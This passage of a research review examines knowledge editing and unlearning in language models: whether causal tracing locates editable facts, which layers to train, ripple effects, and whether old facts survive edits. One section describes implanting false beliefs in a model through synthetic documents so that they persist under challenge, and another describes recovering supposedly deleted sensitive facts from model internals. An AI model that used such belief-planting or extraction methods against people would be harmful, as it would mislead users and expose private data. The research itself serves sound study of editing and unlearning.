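Facts with stronger tracing effects at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and editing success. They should have been easier to edit if editing worked best where the model stores a fact. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the results from all layers together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

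When nearly every edit scores above 96 per cent, tracing has little variation left to predict, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But tracing did no better where scores varied more. For paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance, and tracing raised that to 30.3. For ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, with a cap on how far each weight could move, the choice of layer explained 75.6 per cent, and tracing raised that to 75.8.

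Hase and colleagues checked whether the result might arise because facts are spread so thinly over the layers that an edit always hits part of one. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added 0.2 percentage points. The conclusion also held for a second dataset of questions, for GPT-2 XL, and for a different method that locates facts by setting vectors to zero instead of repairing them.

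Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps to erase it. They lowered the probability of the true answer without choosing a replacement, using 489 facts whose true answers started with a probability of at least 0.02. Tracing raised the explained variance from 85.7 to 85.8 per cent with ROME and made no difference with MEMIT.

Tracing helped most in a task with no practical use. The model was trained to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, as in tracing. Even then, the largest gain was 3.2 points, with fine-tuning over five layers.

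### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

An edit can work far from where the original fact is stored because the answer depends on the sum of what all the layers add to the residual stream. In a simplified example, layers 16 to 20 together give "Paris" a lead of 4 points over "Rome" in the final scores. An edit that adds 6 points for "Rome" changes the answer whether it is made at layer 6 or layer 25, and in both cases the 4 points for "Paris" remain.

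Hase and colleagues similarly propose that a single edited layer can override information that builds up over five or ten others. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving suitable input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers severely damages it. One would therefore expect the point at which information enters to matter more than it did.

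Causal tracing and editing therefore show different things. Tracing finds vectors that carry the information needed for an answer, while a successful edit shows where one can intervene to control the answer. Many studies claim to have located a behaviour and cite a successful intervention there as proof. This is weak evidence unless other locations were also tested, because the same intervention might have worked almost anywhere.

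Tracing was still useful in drawing attention to the last token of the subject, because ROME works better on average when it reads its key there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues studied only short English prompts about subject-object relations, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they caution that other forms of knowledge may behave differently.

The possibility of an override is a problem for unlearning, which aims to delete the fact. High scores on the edited prompt can't show whether some layers still supply "Paris". An editor who only wants the model to say "Rome" may not care whether they do.

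### Training only the layers that look a fact up

Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but they argue that another way of choosing layers does help. Methods that measure effects on the final output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick the later components that extract an answer, because these affect the output most directly, rather than the MLP layers that look it up. Changing only the extraction components leaves the old fact in the model, and another kind of question may still retrieve it. Guo and colleagues therefore train only the lookup layers.

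They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their main dataset pairs each of 1,567 athletes with basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the vectors at each layer. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they trained the MLPs in those layers.

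CounterFact has too many different answers for this kind of probe, so the researchers first identified the attention heads and MLPs that directly raised the score of the right answer over a wrong one. They then searched for earlier MLPs that affected the answer through those components, and called these the lookup layers.

They fine-tuned each selection of components with the same combination of three losses, for the new answers, the facts to keep, and general text. Most selections contained the same number of parameters, which was large compared with the single matrix that ROME changes. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, the lookup layers held more than 1.1 billion parameters.

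Every selection of components performed about equally well in the format used for training, much as the results of Hase and colleagues would suggest. Differences emerged when Guo and colleagues tested the same facts with multiple-choice questions. After they had reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to a wrong sport, the models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than any others, by a margin of more than 40 per cent. The margin was small when they changed all the athletes in one sport to golf. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers again gave the best multiple-choice results. It also did best on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, except in one case where a random selection of components did better on paraphrases.

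In a separate experiment, the researchers removed facts without replacing them. They trained the models to stop naming basketball as the sport of basketball players but to keep answering correctly about everyone else. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, is included to detect general damage.

| Components trained | Basketball, trained format | Basketball, multiple choice | Other sports | MMLU |
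|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The most striking row is for attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing. The model never gave the right sport in the trained format, but it picked the right answer, basketball, more than three times out of four when it could choose from four options. Testing only the trained format would have made the unlearning look complete.

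The last row complicates the argument for careful localisation, because in this experiment restricting training to the wrong components worked much worse than not restricting it at all. Training the whole model reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 19.6 per cent, already below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Training only the lookup layers improved on this by less than 9 points, while training the components chosen by causal tracing made the result worse by more than 65 points.

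The relearning test gave similar results. After retraining on the true sports of half the reassigned athletes, models edited at components chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information about the other half, while models with edited lookup layers recovered about 20 per cent. But training the whole model, all the MLPs or even a random selection was again competitive with editing the lookup layers.

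The researchers learned little from relearning on their other tasks. After an edit to a whole sport, every model regained full accuracy, which is unsurprising because a model that has relearned that half of the players play basketball can guess that the rest do too. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7 per cent, so the test was of little use for comparing methods.

Guo and colleagues also applied their probes to the edited models. When the edits targeted components chosen by output-based methods, the probes could still recover the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy. When the edits targeted the lookup layers, the probes recovered the original sport less often and detected the new one in earlier layers. This supports the claim that the old fact survives some edits, but part of the result follows from the design, because changing a late layer cannot alter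 the vectors in earlier layers, where a probe will therefore still find the old sport. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or all its MLPs also gave results close to those for the lookup layers.

To see where other methods make their changes, the researchers switched off about 6 million selected weights and counted how many fell in each part of the network. When the weights could come from anywhere in the model, the selection included 1.3 per cent of those in the extraction heads and 0.10 per cent of those in the lookup layers. This fits their account that training takes the shortest route to a different output. But for components chosen by causal tracing, the shares were almost equal, at 0.11 per cent of the extraction heads and 0.13 per cent of the lookup layers, so a preference for extraction heads cannot explain why those edits were so fragile.

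The results of Hase et al. and Guo et al. are consistent if two outcomes are considered separately. The choice of layer matters little for whether the edited prompt produces the new answer, but it can matter a great deal for whether the old answer survives in other formats. Researchers who report only the first outcome may conclude that location is irrelevant.

### Confining new knowledge and behaviour to some layers

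All of these experiments concern facts, so they cannot show whether facts are more local than other content. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared different kinds of content directly in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*. They used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of new content, applying it either to all 32 layers or to a band of eight early, middle or late layers.

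The content was artificial, with 25 items of each of five kinds. These were new words (for example, "daxel", meaning a bird), new facts (the capital of an invented country, Norvessa, is Lumo), behavioural rules (the model must ask for a recipient when a user requests an email without naming one), rules of cause and effect (opening Valve A lowers the temperature) and procedures (a device is ready only after setup, activation and verification).

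Ramnauth and Scassellati measured acquisition (accuracy on direct and reworded questions) and transfer (accuracy in less familiar contexts). Each cell gives acquisition, then transfer, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

| New content | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 99.7 / 84.9 | 97.2 / 40.6 | 86.4 / 50.7 | 76.3 / 55.0 |
| Fact | 89.6 / 82.0 | 32.4 / 20.4 | 38.0 / 35.3 | 52.1 / 63.1 |
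| Behavioural rule | 94.0 / 94.2 | 84.1 / 88.2 | 88.0 / 90.4 | 93.1 / 87.6 |
| Cause and effect | 100.0 / 80.2 | 93.5 / 55.1 | 98.5 / 68.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 |
| Procedure | 82.7 / 68.7 | 74.9 / 33.8 | 75.6 / 62.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 |

Confining the change to one band of layers reduced acquisition more for facts than for any of the other four kinds of content. Acquisition of facts fell from 89.6 per cent with all layers to 52.1 per cent with late layers only, and the other bands did worse. For behavioural rules, it fell only from 94.0 to 93.1 per cent. These results are evidence against a simple rule that facts are local and behaviour is not.

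The size of the adapter does not explain the difference. Ramnauth and Scassellati reduced the LoRA rank of the all-layer adapter from 8 to 2, so that it had about as many parameters as an adapter confined to eight layers. Facts still reached 87.2 per cent with all layers, compared with 50.9 per cent with late layers. For behavioural rules, late layers did slightly better, at 94.8 per cent against 91.3. Learning these facts seems to require small changes in many layers rather than larger changes in a few.

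Behaviour was less local when the test was whether the model also avoided applying a rule where it did not apply. For example, the model should not ask for a recipient if the user has already named Maya. Adapters in late layers passed this test 64.2 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 per cent for middle layers and 89.6 per cent for all layers. Training late layers was enough for the model to learn the action, but it learned when to use it better with adapters in the middle layers.

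The behavioural rules may also have been easier to learn than the facts. With one training example for each rule or fact, an adapter in all layers reached 83.2 per cent acquisition on the rules and 2.4 per cent on the facts. A model can infer from the situation that it should ask for a missing recipient, but it cannot infer Lumo from the name Norvessa. The comparison may therefore reflect the difference between predictable and arbitrary content as much as the difference between behaviour and facts.

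The model also expressed each rule by producing a fixed label, such as ASK_FOR_RECIPIENT. Because such a label is a short answer to a recognisable situation, it is more like a fact than like Hemingway's prose, which involves a choice at nearly every word. The study shows that some behaviour can be confined to a few layers, but it only adds content to a model and does not test prose style. Whether a writing style could be confined in this way, or deleted, remains open.

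Guo and colleagues had the best results removing facts when they edited early lookup layers, but early layers were the worst place to add a fact. The results may differ because the tasks do. A model that is learning about Norvessa has no old answer to remove, and a late layer can supply "Lumo" without any change to the lookup. Removing basketball from thousands of possible questions requires changing what those questions have in common, which may lie much earlier in the network. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment here compares adding and removing the same facts in the same layers.

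Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In these four models and Llama, late layers beat early ones for transferring facts, and middle layers beat late ones for withholding a rule. Other patterns varied between models. For new words, early layers beat late ones by 20.8 points in Llama but trailed them by 47.7 points in Qwen. Across all the results, the choice of model explained 34.2 per cent of the variation in the layer profiles, and the kind of content explained 25.0 per cent. The researchers used training settings chosen for Llama on every model, which probably exaggerates the differences between models. They also warn against treating the layer profiles as evidence of separate modules for words, facts and behaviour.

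### Testing every layer on synthetic facts

Nobody knows exactly which facts a large model trained on web text has learned or how those facts are related. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, avoid this problem by generating all the training data themselves. Each fact is a combination of numbers, such as subject 125, relation 2, object 48. They trained a model with six layers and 31 million parameters on 120,000 subjects, each with six relations and 400 possible objects per relation, until it recalled about 95 per cent of the facts. The model is small enough for them to try every combination of layers.

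One study compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and ROME. When the task was to change a single fact, LoRA at rank 32 succeeded and preserved other facts well, while ROME failed about 5 per cent of the time. Rank 32 was also enough to change ten facts that shared an object to the same new object. Changing ten facts to ten different objects took a rank of at least 64, and raising the rank further reduced accuracy on everything else. All three tasks involved short facts, but the one with the most independent changes needed a less restricted update.

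The hardest task was to make the model forget a whole relation, which Iofinova and Alistarh simulated by giving every subject the same object for it. Training on 5 per cent of the subjects was enough to change the answer for nearly all of them. But accuracy on the remaining facts fell to between 70 and 80 per cent, even though the model could in principle have learned one new rule for its output without changing its stored facts.

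The best layers to change depended on the method. With fine-tuning, changing only the MLP or only the attention part of a single layer could be enough for one edit or for ten, and any combination of two or more layers was enough. The choice mattered more for ten edits, where training the MLP in the first or last layer, or the attention part of the last, did the least damage to other facts. ROME depended heavily on editing the first layer. A version of causal tracing also pointed to the first layer, which made it a good guide for ROME, but it did not reveal the advantage of the last layers in fine-tuning. Tracing's usefulness may therefore depend on the editing method, although Hase and colleagues found it of little use even for ROME in much larger models.

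When only one fact was changed, training fewer layers generally preserved more of the model's other knowledge, but with ten facts, training more layers tended to help. This gives some support for confining small edits to a few layers, though the support is already weaker at ten facts.

Iofinova and Alistarh also built datasets in which facts depend on each other, including one where the first relation completely determined the second. ROME changed the first relation every time, but the second changed with it in only 90 per cent of cases. When the researchers used full fine-tuning to make the model forget the first relation everywhere, the second remained almost untouched, so anyone who knew the link could recover the deleted information. Lower-rank updates carried over to the second relation more often. LoRA could remove most of the second relation or leave nearly all of it in place, depending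 on which layers they trained.

Another dataset imitated chains such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed where she lived, whichever method the researchers used. The model had probably never learned to connect the statements. It could hold only about 80,000 such subjects, although storing each employer's location once would have taken very little space. If it memorised Mary's town as a separate fact, as seems likely, editing her employer would not have updated the town, regardless of which layer was changed.

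## How far does a changed fact reach beyond the prompt used to change it?

When Mary takes a job at another company, other facts about her change, such as the town she works in and the names of her colleagues. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, tests whether an edited model's answers reflect them, and prominent editing methods often failed to produce them consistently.

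An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change the model's answers to related questions. The model should give the new city when the question is reworded or uses another name for the tower, and it should list the tower among the sights of Rome. It should also infer that visitors have to travel to Italy, and send a tourist there when it plans a holiday. Edits tend to work less well the more a question differs from the edited prompt, but some fail even on that prompt when the model has to write its answer unaided.

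### Other wordings, other names and the word "not"

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how rewording ordinary quiz questions affects an edited model's accuracy. Their benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three public collections. One edit teaches a model to answer "Horacio Coppola" to the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the reworded question is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" The researchers used only questions that a model had previously got wrong, and made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The edited model wrote its answer freely, and another language model judged whether it was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning.

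| Model | Question | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (chat) | Edited | 58.5 | 55.2 | 61.1 |
| | Reworded | 41.1 | 45.0 | 56.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Edited | 55.5 | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| | Reworded | 43.5 | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Edited | 69.1 | 64.9 | 56.0 |
| | Reworded | 57.0 | 56.6 | 57.6 |

Rewording lowered ROME's score by 12 to 17 points, MEMIT's by 8 to 10, and FT-M's by at most 6. The results for the edited questions are more surprising, because these are single edits, and ROME had scored almost 100 per cent in that setting.

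The older CounterFact scores were high partly because the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. When Yang and colleagues counted how many words of the new answer the model got right, ROME scored between 42 and 47 per cent on CounterFact paraphrases, compared with 99.1 per cent on GPT-J in 2022. They used different models from the 2022 study, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole gap.

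In theory, an edit should carry over less well to a prompt that uses a new name for the subject than to one that uses a new verb. An edit made at "Tower" affects the nickname "the Iron Lady" only as far as the key at "Lady" overlaps with the edited one. If the model's early layers turn both names into similar vectors, the edit carries over. A reversed question, such as "Which famous tower stands in Rome?", may not produce the edited key at all. Ordinary training has a similar weakness, which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023 after finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

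Words that come after the subject cause the opposite problem, because the edit applies where it should not. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After this edit, "English" is a wrong continuation of the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, in batches of 100, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.2 per cent of the plain prompts and 69.4 per cent of the negated ones. Models edited with negated sentences, such as "is not English", still gave the negated answer to 81.5 per cent of the plain prompts.

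Both results follow fairly directly from how these editors work. A position in a transformer receives no information from later positions, so the key at "Darrieux" is identical whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". The edit makes the same change at that position in both sentences, and only processing at later positions can account for the "not". To find the new value, the editor searches for a vector that makes "English" probable, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture makes an image classifier name the wrong animal.

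The paper's claim that all nine tested editing methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, the model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 77.5 per cent of plain prompts but only 6.2 per cent of negated ones. The results also include no baseline for negated prompts about unedited facts. If a model often completes "is not" with the usual answer even without editing, some of the 69.4 per cent reflects a general weakness with negation.

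Liu and colleagues also turned each edit into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. After editing with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B labelled 64.6 per cent of the edited CounterFact statements true. AlphaEdit did best, with 76.5 per cent. On Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT scored 93.4 per cent when the model had to produce the new answer, but only 37.3 per cent when it had to confirm it. The confirmation scores are slightly too low because the researchers left out statements that the model had labelled true both before and after the edit. Even so, many of these models would give English as Darrieux's mother tongue and then label that statement false when asked directly.

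### Questions that take a second step

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome has to combine that new fact with an old one, that Rome is in Italy, to name the country where the tower stands. *MQuAKE* (2023) is a benchmark of such multi-hop questions. In one of its tests, researchers edited GPT-J to reflect real changes in the world, such as a new head of state. Every editing method except fine-tuning was nearly perfect on the edited facts, but accuracy on questions that combined an edited fact with others fell well below that of the unedited model. It fell further when the researchers made hundreds or thousands of edits at once.

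The edited model performed substantially better when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. One likely reason is that once the model has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the word "Rome" is part of the text, and the model can find its country using knowledge that the edit did not change. Without that sentence, the model must find Rome internally and then look up its country in the remaining layers. The editor's search for a new value vector doesn't ensure that later layers can use that vector to start another lookup. Results on RippleEdits are consistent with this explanation, since the best method there states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights.

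The training text also affects whether a model can reason with a new fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that learned this fact should be able to say whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The researchers marked every answer twice. Strict marking required the right conclusion, that the container would melt, while lenient marking also accepted an answer that only stated the relevant fact. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model could repeat a fact but not use it.

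When the training data repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones. With 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Training eight times longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. Training on 24 varied prompts that asked only for recall and restatement did improve those answers, cutting the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even though the prompts included no examples of conclusions drawn from the fact.

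This was fine-tuning rather than a weight edit, but it suggests a reason edits generalize poorly beyond the prompt used to make them. ROME works from little more than one short sentence and its answer, which is closer to the repeated statement than to the varied examples.

### Answers the model has to write by itself

Many editing studies test a model by teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier words of the correct answer while the model predicts the next one. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and, for simplicity, each name is one token. If the edited model begins with "Albert", the test program marks an error and replaces it with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the second token. The model then predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen", and scores two out of three. In a conversation, the model would have continued from "Albert", probably with "Einstein".

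Teacher forcing inflates scores more for longer answers. If a model predicts each token correctly 90 per cent of the time when all the earlier tokens are right, its average score under teacher forcing is 90 per cent at any length. But its chance of writing the whole answer correctly by itself is about 73 per cent (0.9³) for three tokens and about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) for ten.

The usual tests also reveal the length of the answer, because they cut the output off after as many tokens as the correct answer contains. Anything the model would have written after that isn't scored. Yang and colleagues measured these effects on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions from QAEdit. The first row of the table shows the usual test, and each later row adds one change that makes the test more realistic. GRACE, like WISE, stores its edits outside the original weights.

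| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A judge marks the answer as a whole | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

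Removing teacher forcing, so that the model had to continue from its own words, lowered ROME's score by about 8 points, and letting the model decide where to stop lowered it by almost 23. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without the task instructions, removing teacher forcing lowered the score by only 2 points, while letting the model decide where to stop lowered it by nearly 48.

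Most of ROME's lost score therefore comes from what the model writes after a correct beginning. One edited model correctly named Röntgen, then repeated his name until the output ended. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, contradicted itself by writing "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Both answers are defective for a user, but a judge that rejects both treats poor writing the same as missing knowledge, so the last row of the table probably understates how often the model had acquired the fact.

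Yang and colleagues lead with the finding that editing methods averaged 38.5 per cent on QAEdit, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. That average, for Llama 2, includes WISE at 21.6 per cent and GRACE at 1.2 per cent. It understates the performance of methods that change the original weights directly, since ROME, MEMIT and FT-M all scored considerably higher, as the first table shows. MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight change, scored 33.3 per cent.

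### Tasks in which nobody asks about the fact

A person who has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will use that knowledge even when no one asks about the tower. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model also uses inserted facts this way. They inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. One was that cakes are normally baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

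The researchers first wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact was true. For weight editing, they broke this description into single-sentence claims and rewrote them in the subject-and-object form that AlphaEdit needs. For the alternative, synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that agreed with the description, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then used LoRA to train the target model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also tried telling the model the false fact in a persuasive system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

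Three kinds of test measured how far each false fact had spread. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about a direct consequence (temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries), and make a rough calculation that depends on how hot the ovens run, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each response was closer to the true fact or the false one.

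Models trained on documents used the false facts in practical tasks and indirect reasoning, although the most absurd facts transferred less well. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests, often inserting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent set of beliefs around it. Generating more rewrites of each claim didn't consistently help.

The difference persisted when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against it for four turns. Document-trained models usually kept the inserted fact, while edited models did not. Models given the fact in a system prompt used it well in the practical tasks but often abandoned it in the debate.

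The comparison favours documents in two respects. First, the facts were short narratives, whereas AlphaEdit needs single associations with a compact subject and object. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a claim about the margin by which a Kansas abortion amendment passed in 2022. If the edit omits the context, the model can't connect the claim to the others, but if it includes the context, the key represents the whole phrase instead of just the subject. Second, the documents amounted to about 20 million tokens for each fact, which is a lot of training text for a detail such as an oven temperature. AlphaEdit might compare better on a simple change of city, but many facts that people would want to correct are connected to others, as the Kansas claim is.

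The document-trained facts spread because the documents were varied. When the researchers used more distinct prompts to generate the documents, keeping the total at 40,000, answers to direct questions hardly changed but performance on the indirect tests improved greatly. Varied examples had similarly helped the Qwen3 models learn about Zorvathine. The rank of the weight change mattered less. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than the usual rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents but performed strongly after ten. A change of very low rank can therefore spread a fact to many contexts if the training text is varied enough.

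A fact can also spread too far. Models trained only on the synthetic documents brought up the inserted fact in barely related conversations. Mixing in web pages reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with a tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. The final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original did. Facts that contradicted basic science remained fragile. A model trained on synthetic documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

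### Is the old fact still there?

A model that answers "Rome" in every test may still contain the original fact, "Paris". Slocum and colleagues used probes to look for an internal sign of truth and found that, after document training, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the original as false. This doesn't show that training removed the original fact, because a system prompt, which changes no weights, had much the same effect on the probes. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate false inserted facts from true ones, still classified most of the false ones correctly. It missed only some of the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events.

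Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tried to recover facts that had been deleted with editing methods such as ROME. They counted a fact as recovered if it appeared among 20 candidate answers. They recovered 38 per cent of the facts when they used the model's internal vectors, and 29 per cent when they rephrased the question and used only the model's outputs.

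Twenty candidates is a generous allowance for some facts, such as a person's mother tongue, because twenty sensible guesses would often include the right one even if the model contained no trace of it. The allowance makes more sense for a password or a home address, which nobody could guess and which an attacker may be able to check. One of the defences Patil and colleagues developed reduced recovery from internal vectors to 2.4 per cent, down from 38 per cent, without further damage to the model's other knowledge. However, adding reworded examples to the deletion process did not defend effectively against rephrased questions.

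More recent work suggests that the original answer often survives a fact edit as well. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Holmov and colleagues found in 2026 that masking less than 10 per cent of the edited weights reversed more than 70 per cent of ROME and MEMIT edits, including edits not used to find the mask. Undoing a small part of the change should not have restored the old fact if the edit had erased it. This fits the idea that an edit can override an answer that other layers still supply.

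Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a relearning test to look for surviving knowledge. This test only works if the facts used in retraining give no clue to the facts tested afterwards. Birthdays meet this condition, since you can't infer one person's birthday from a stranger's. But when Guo and colleagues retrained models on half the athletes in an edited sport, the models could guess the sport of the other half.

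A new fact can also leave traces after a model stops using it. O'Neill and colleagues taught the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another, and then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered only 1 per cent of the questions correctly by strict marking when trained on repeated statements, compared with 46 per cent when trained on varied examples.

They then measured the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact that the model could no longer use in any answer. Across the 54 cases of complete failure with repeated statements, where a case is one fact in one of three training runs, a median of 69 per cent of the gain from learning the fact remained. For example, a figure that rose from −40 to −10 during learning would have fallen back to −19.3. The model had apparently kept some trace of facts such as those about Zorvathine, but in 68.8 per cent of its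 wrong answers it gave content from a fact it had learned later.

O'Neill and colleagues say that they did not recover the forgotten facts. Their measure relies on one sentence per fact, and training on many invented facts might make any sentence of that kind more probable. A sentence about an invented fact that the model had never seen would be a useful comparison. The 69 per cent figure is therefore evidence that failing to answer is different from forgetting, but it doesn't mean that the model retained 69 per cent of each fact.

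### Damage to related facts

An edit strong enough to change a model's answer to every phrasing of a question may also change answers it should leave alone. The key-overlap formula predicts such damage for subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's key. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which studies transformers trained on an artificial network of facts, proposes a broader cause. It hypothesizes that a model arranges its internal vectors for related things in a regular structure, and that editing one fact can break up that structure. The damage would then affect the model's ability to infer other facts as well as its answers about the edited subject's close neighbours.

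Yang and colleagues found severe damage when edits accumulated. After 1,000 QAEdit edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly and passed at most 2.8 per cent of the tests on unrelated questions. GRACE passed all of the tests on unrelated questions but answered only about 2 per cent of the edited questions correctly. FT-M answered 40.5 per cent of the edited questions correctly on average but failed most of the tests on unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when all the edits were made in one batch, but no method answered 30 per cent of the edited questions correctly after a batch of 1,000.

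*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between editing and unlearning. In its experiments, editing enforced a change more effectively than unlearning, which altered the model's knowledge only modestly, but editing used more computation and carried a greater risk of destabilising the model. However, unlearning by gradient ascent can also ruin a model.

Varied training data does not remove the problem either. When O'Neill and colleagues taught their model twenty facts with varied examples, the variety made the new facts more usable and helped the model retain earlier ones. But afterwards its average score on a small set of unrelated mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent.

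### What "works for facts" can mean

Scores near 100 per cent show only that an edited model prefers the new answer to the old one when the question uses the original words. ROME achieves this very reliably for one fact at a time, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit do so for thousands. When the model had to write an acceptable answer by itself, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on 55 to 69 per cent of the QAEdit questions, and less often when the wording changed. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make models reason and act as though the detailed facts that Slocum and colleagues tried were true, while training on thousands of varied documents often succeeded. None of these results shows that the old fact is gone.

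The contrast with style depends on which of these claims is meant. If one prompt about a bus stop no longer produced short sentences, that would not show that a model had lost Hemingway's style. A fair test of style has to look at free writing on many subjects, so it is closer to the realistic tests, in which single edits by ROME and MEMIT lose at least 30 per cent of their usual score. Some of the apparent advantage of facts may come from easier tests. But a narrow edit to a fact can also be useful, since someone who only needs the right date in reply to a standard question may not care what the model would infer from that date.

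## Why are long memorised passages harder to edit than single facts?

Reciting a page takes several hundred correct tokens in a row, so an error rate that hardly matters for a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location will almost certainly spoil the recitation. Removing a page therefore looks easy, because one wrong token breaks the recitation even though the rest of the text may still be in the model.

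### How small errors add up

When a model writes an answer without teacher forcing, its chance of getting it all right shrinks with each token. The table extends that calculation to whole passages. It assumes that an edit gives each correct token a probability of 98 per cent if the earlier tokens are right, and that the model samples each token from its probabilities. The last column shows the probability each correct token would need for a 90 per cent chance of a perfect copy.

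| Length in tokens | Chance of a perfect copy at 98% per token | Needed per token for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 96.5% |
| 50 | 36% | 99.79% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 99.95% |

Many programs always pick the most probable token rather than sampling. If the right token has a probability of 98 per cent at every position, these programs reproduce the whole text without errors. But an edit may leave a wrong token as the most probable one at some positions. If this happens at 2 per cent of positions, a 200-token text contains about four errors, and after the first one the model continues from text that the editor didn't intend.

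Multiplying token probabilities can also make removal look more complete than it is. If unlearning lowers each token's probability from nearly 100 to 90 per cent, the model recites a 50-token passage without error only 0.5 per cent of the time. The passage would then seem to be gone in a test that counts only exact copies, although the model still gives each token a 90 per cent probability. An edit that breaks a single token can have the same effect. If the model goes wrong at token 20 of 200, a user who supplies the first 20 tokens may get the other 180 word for word. An exact match is easy to check, unlike a score for style, but it's a poor measure of how much of the passage remains in the model.

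### What a model stores when it memorises a passage

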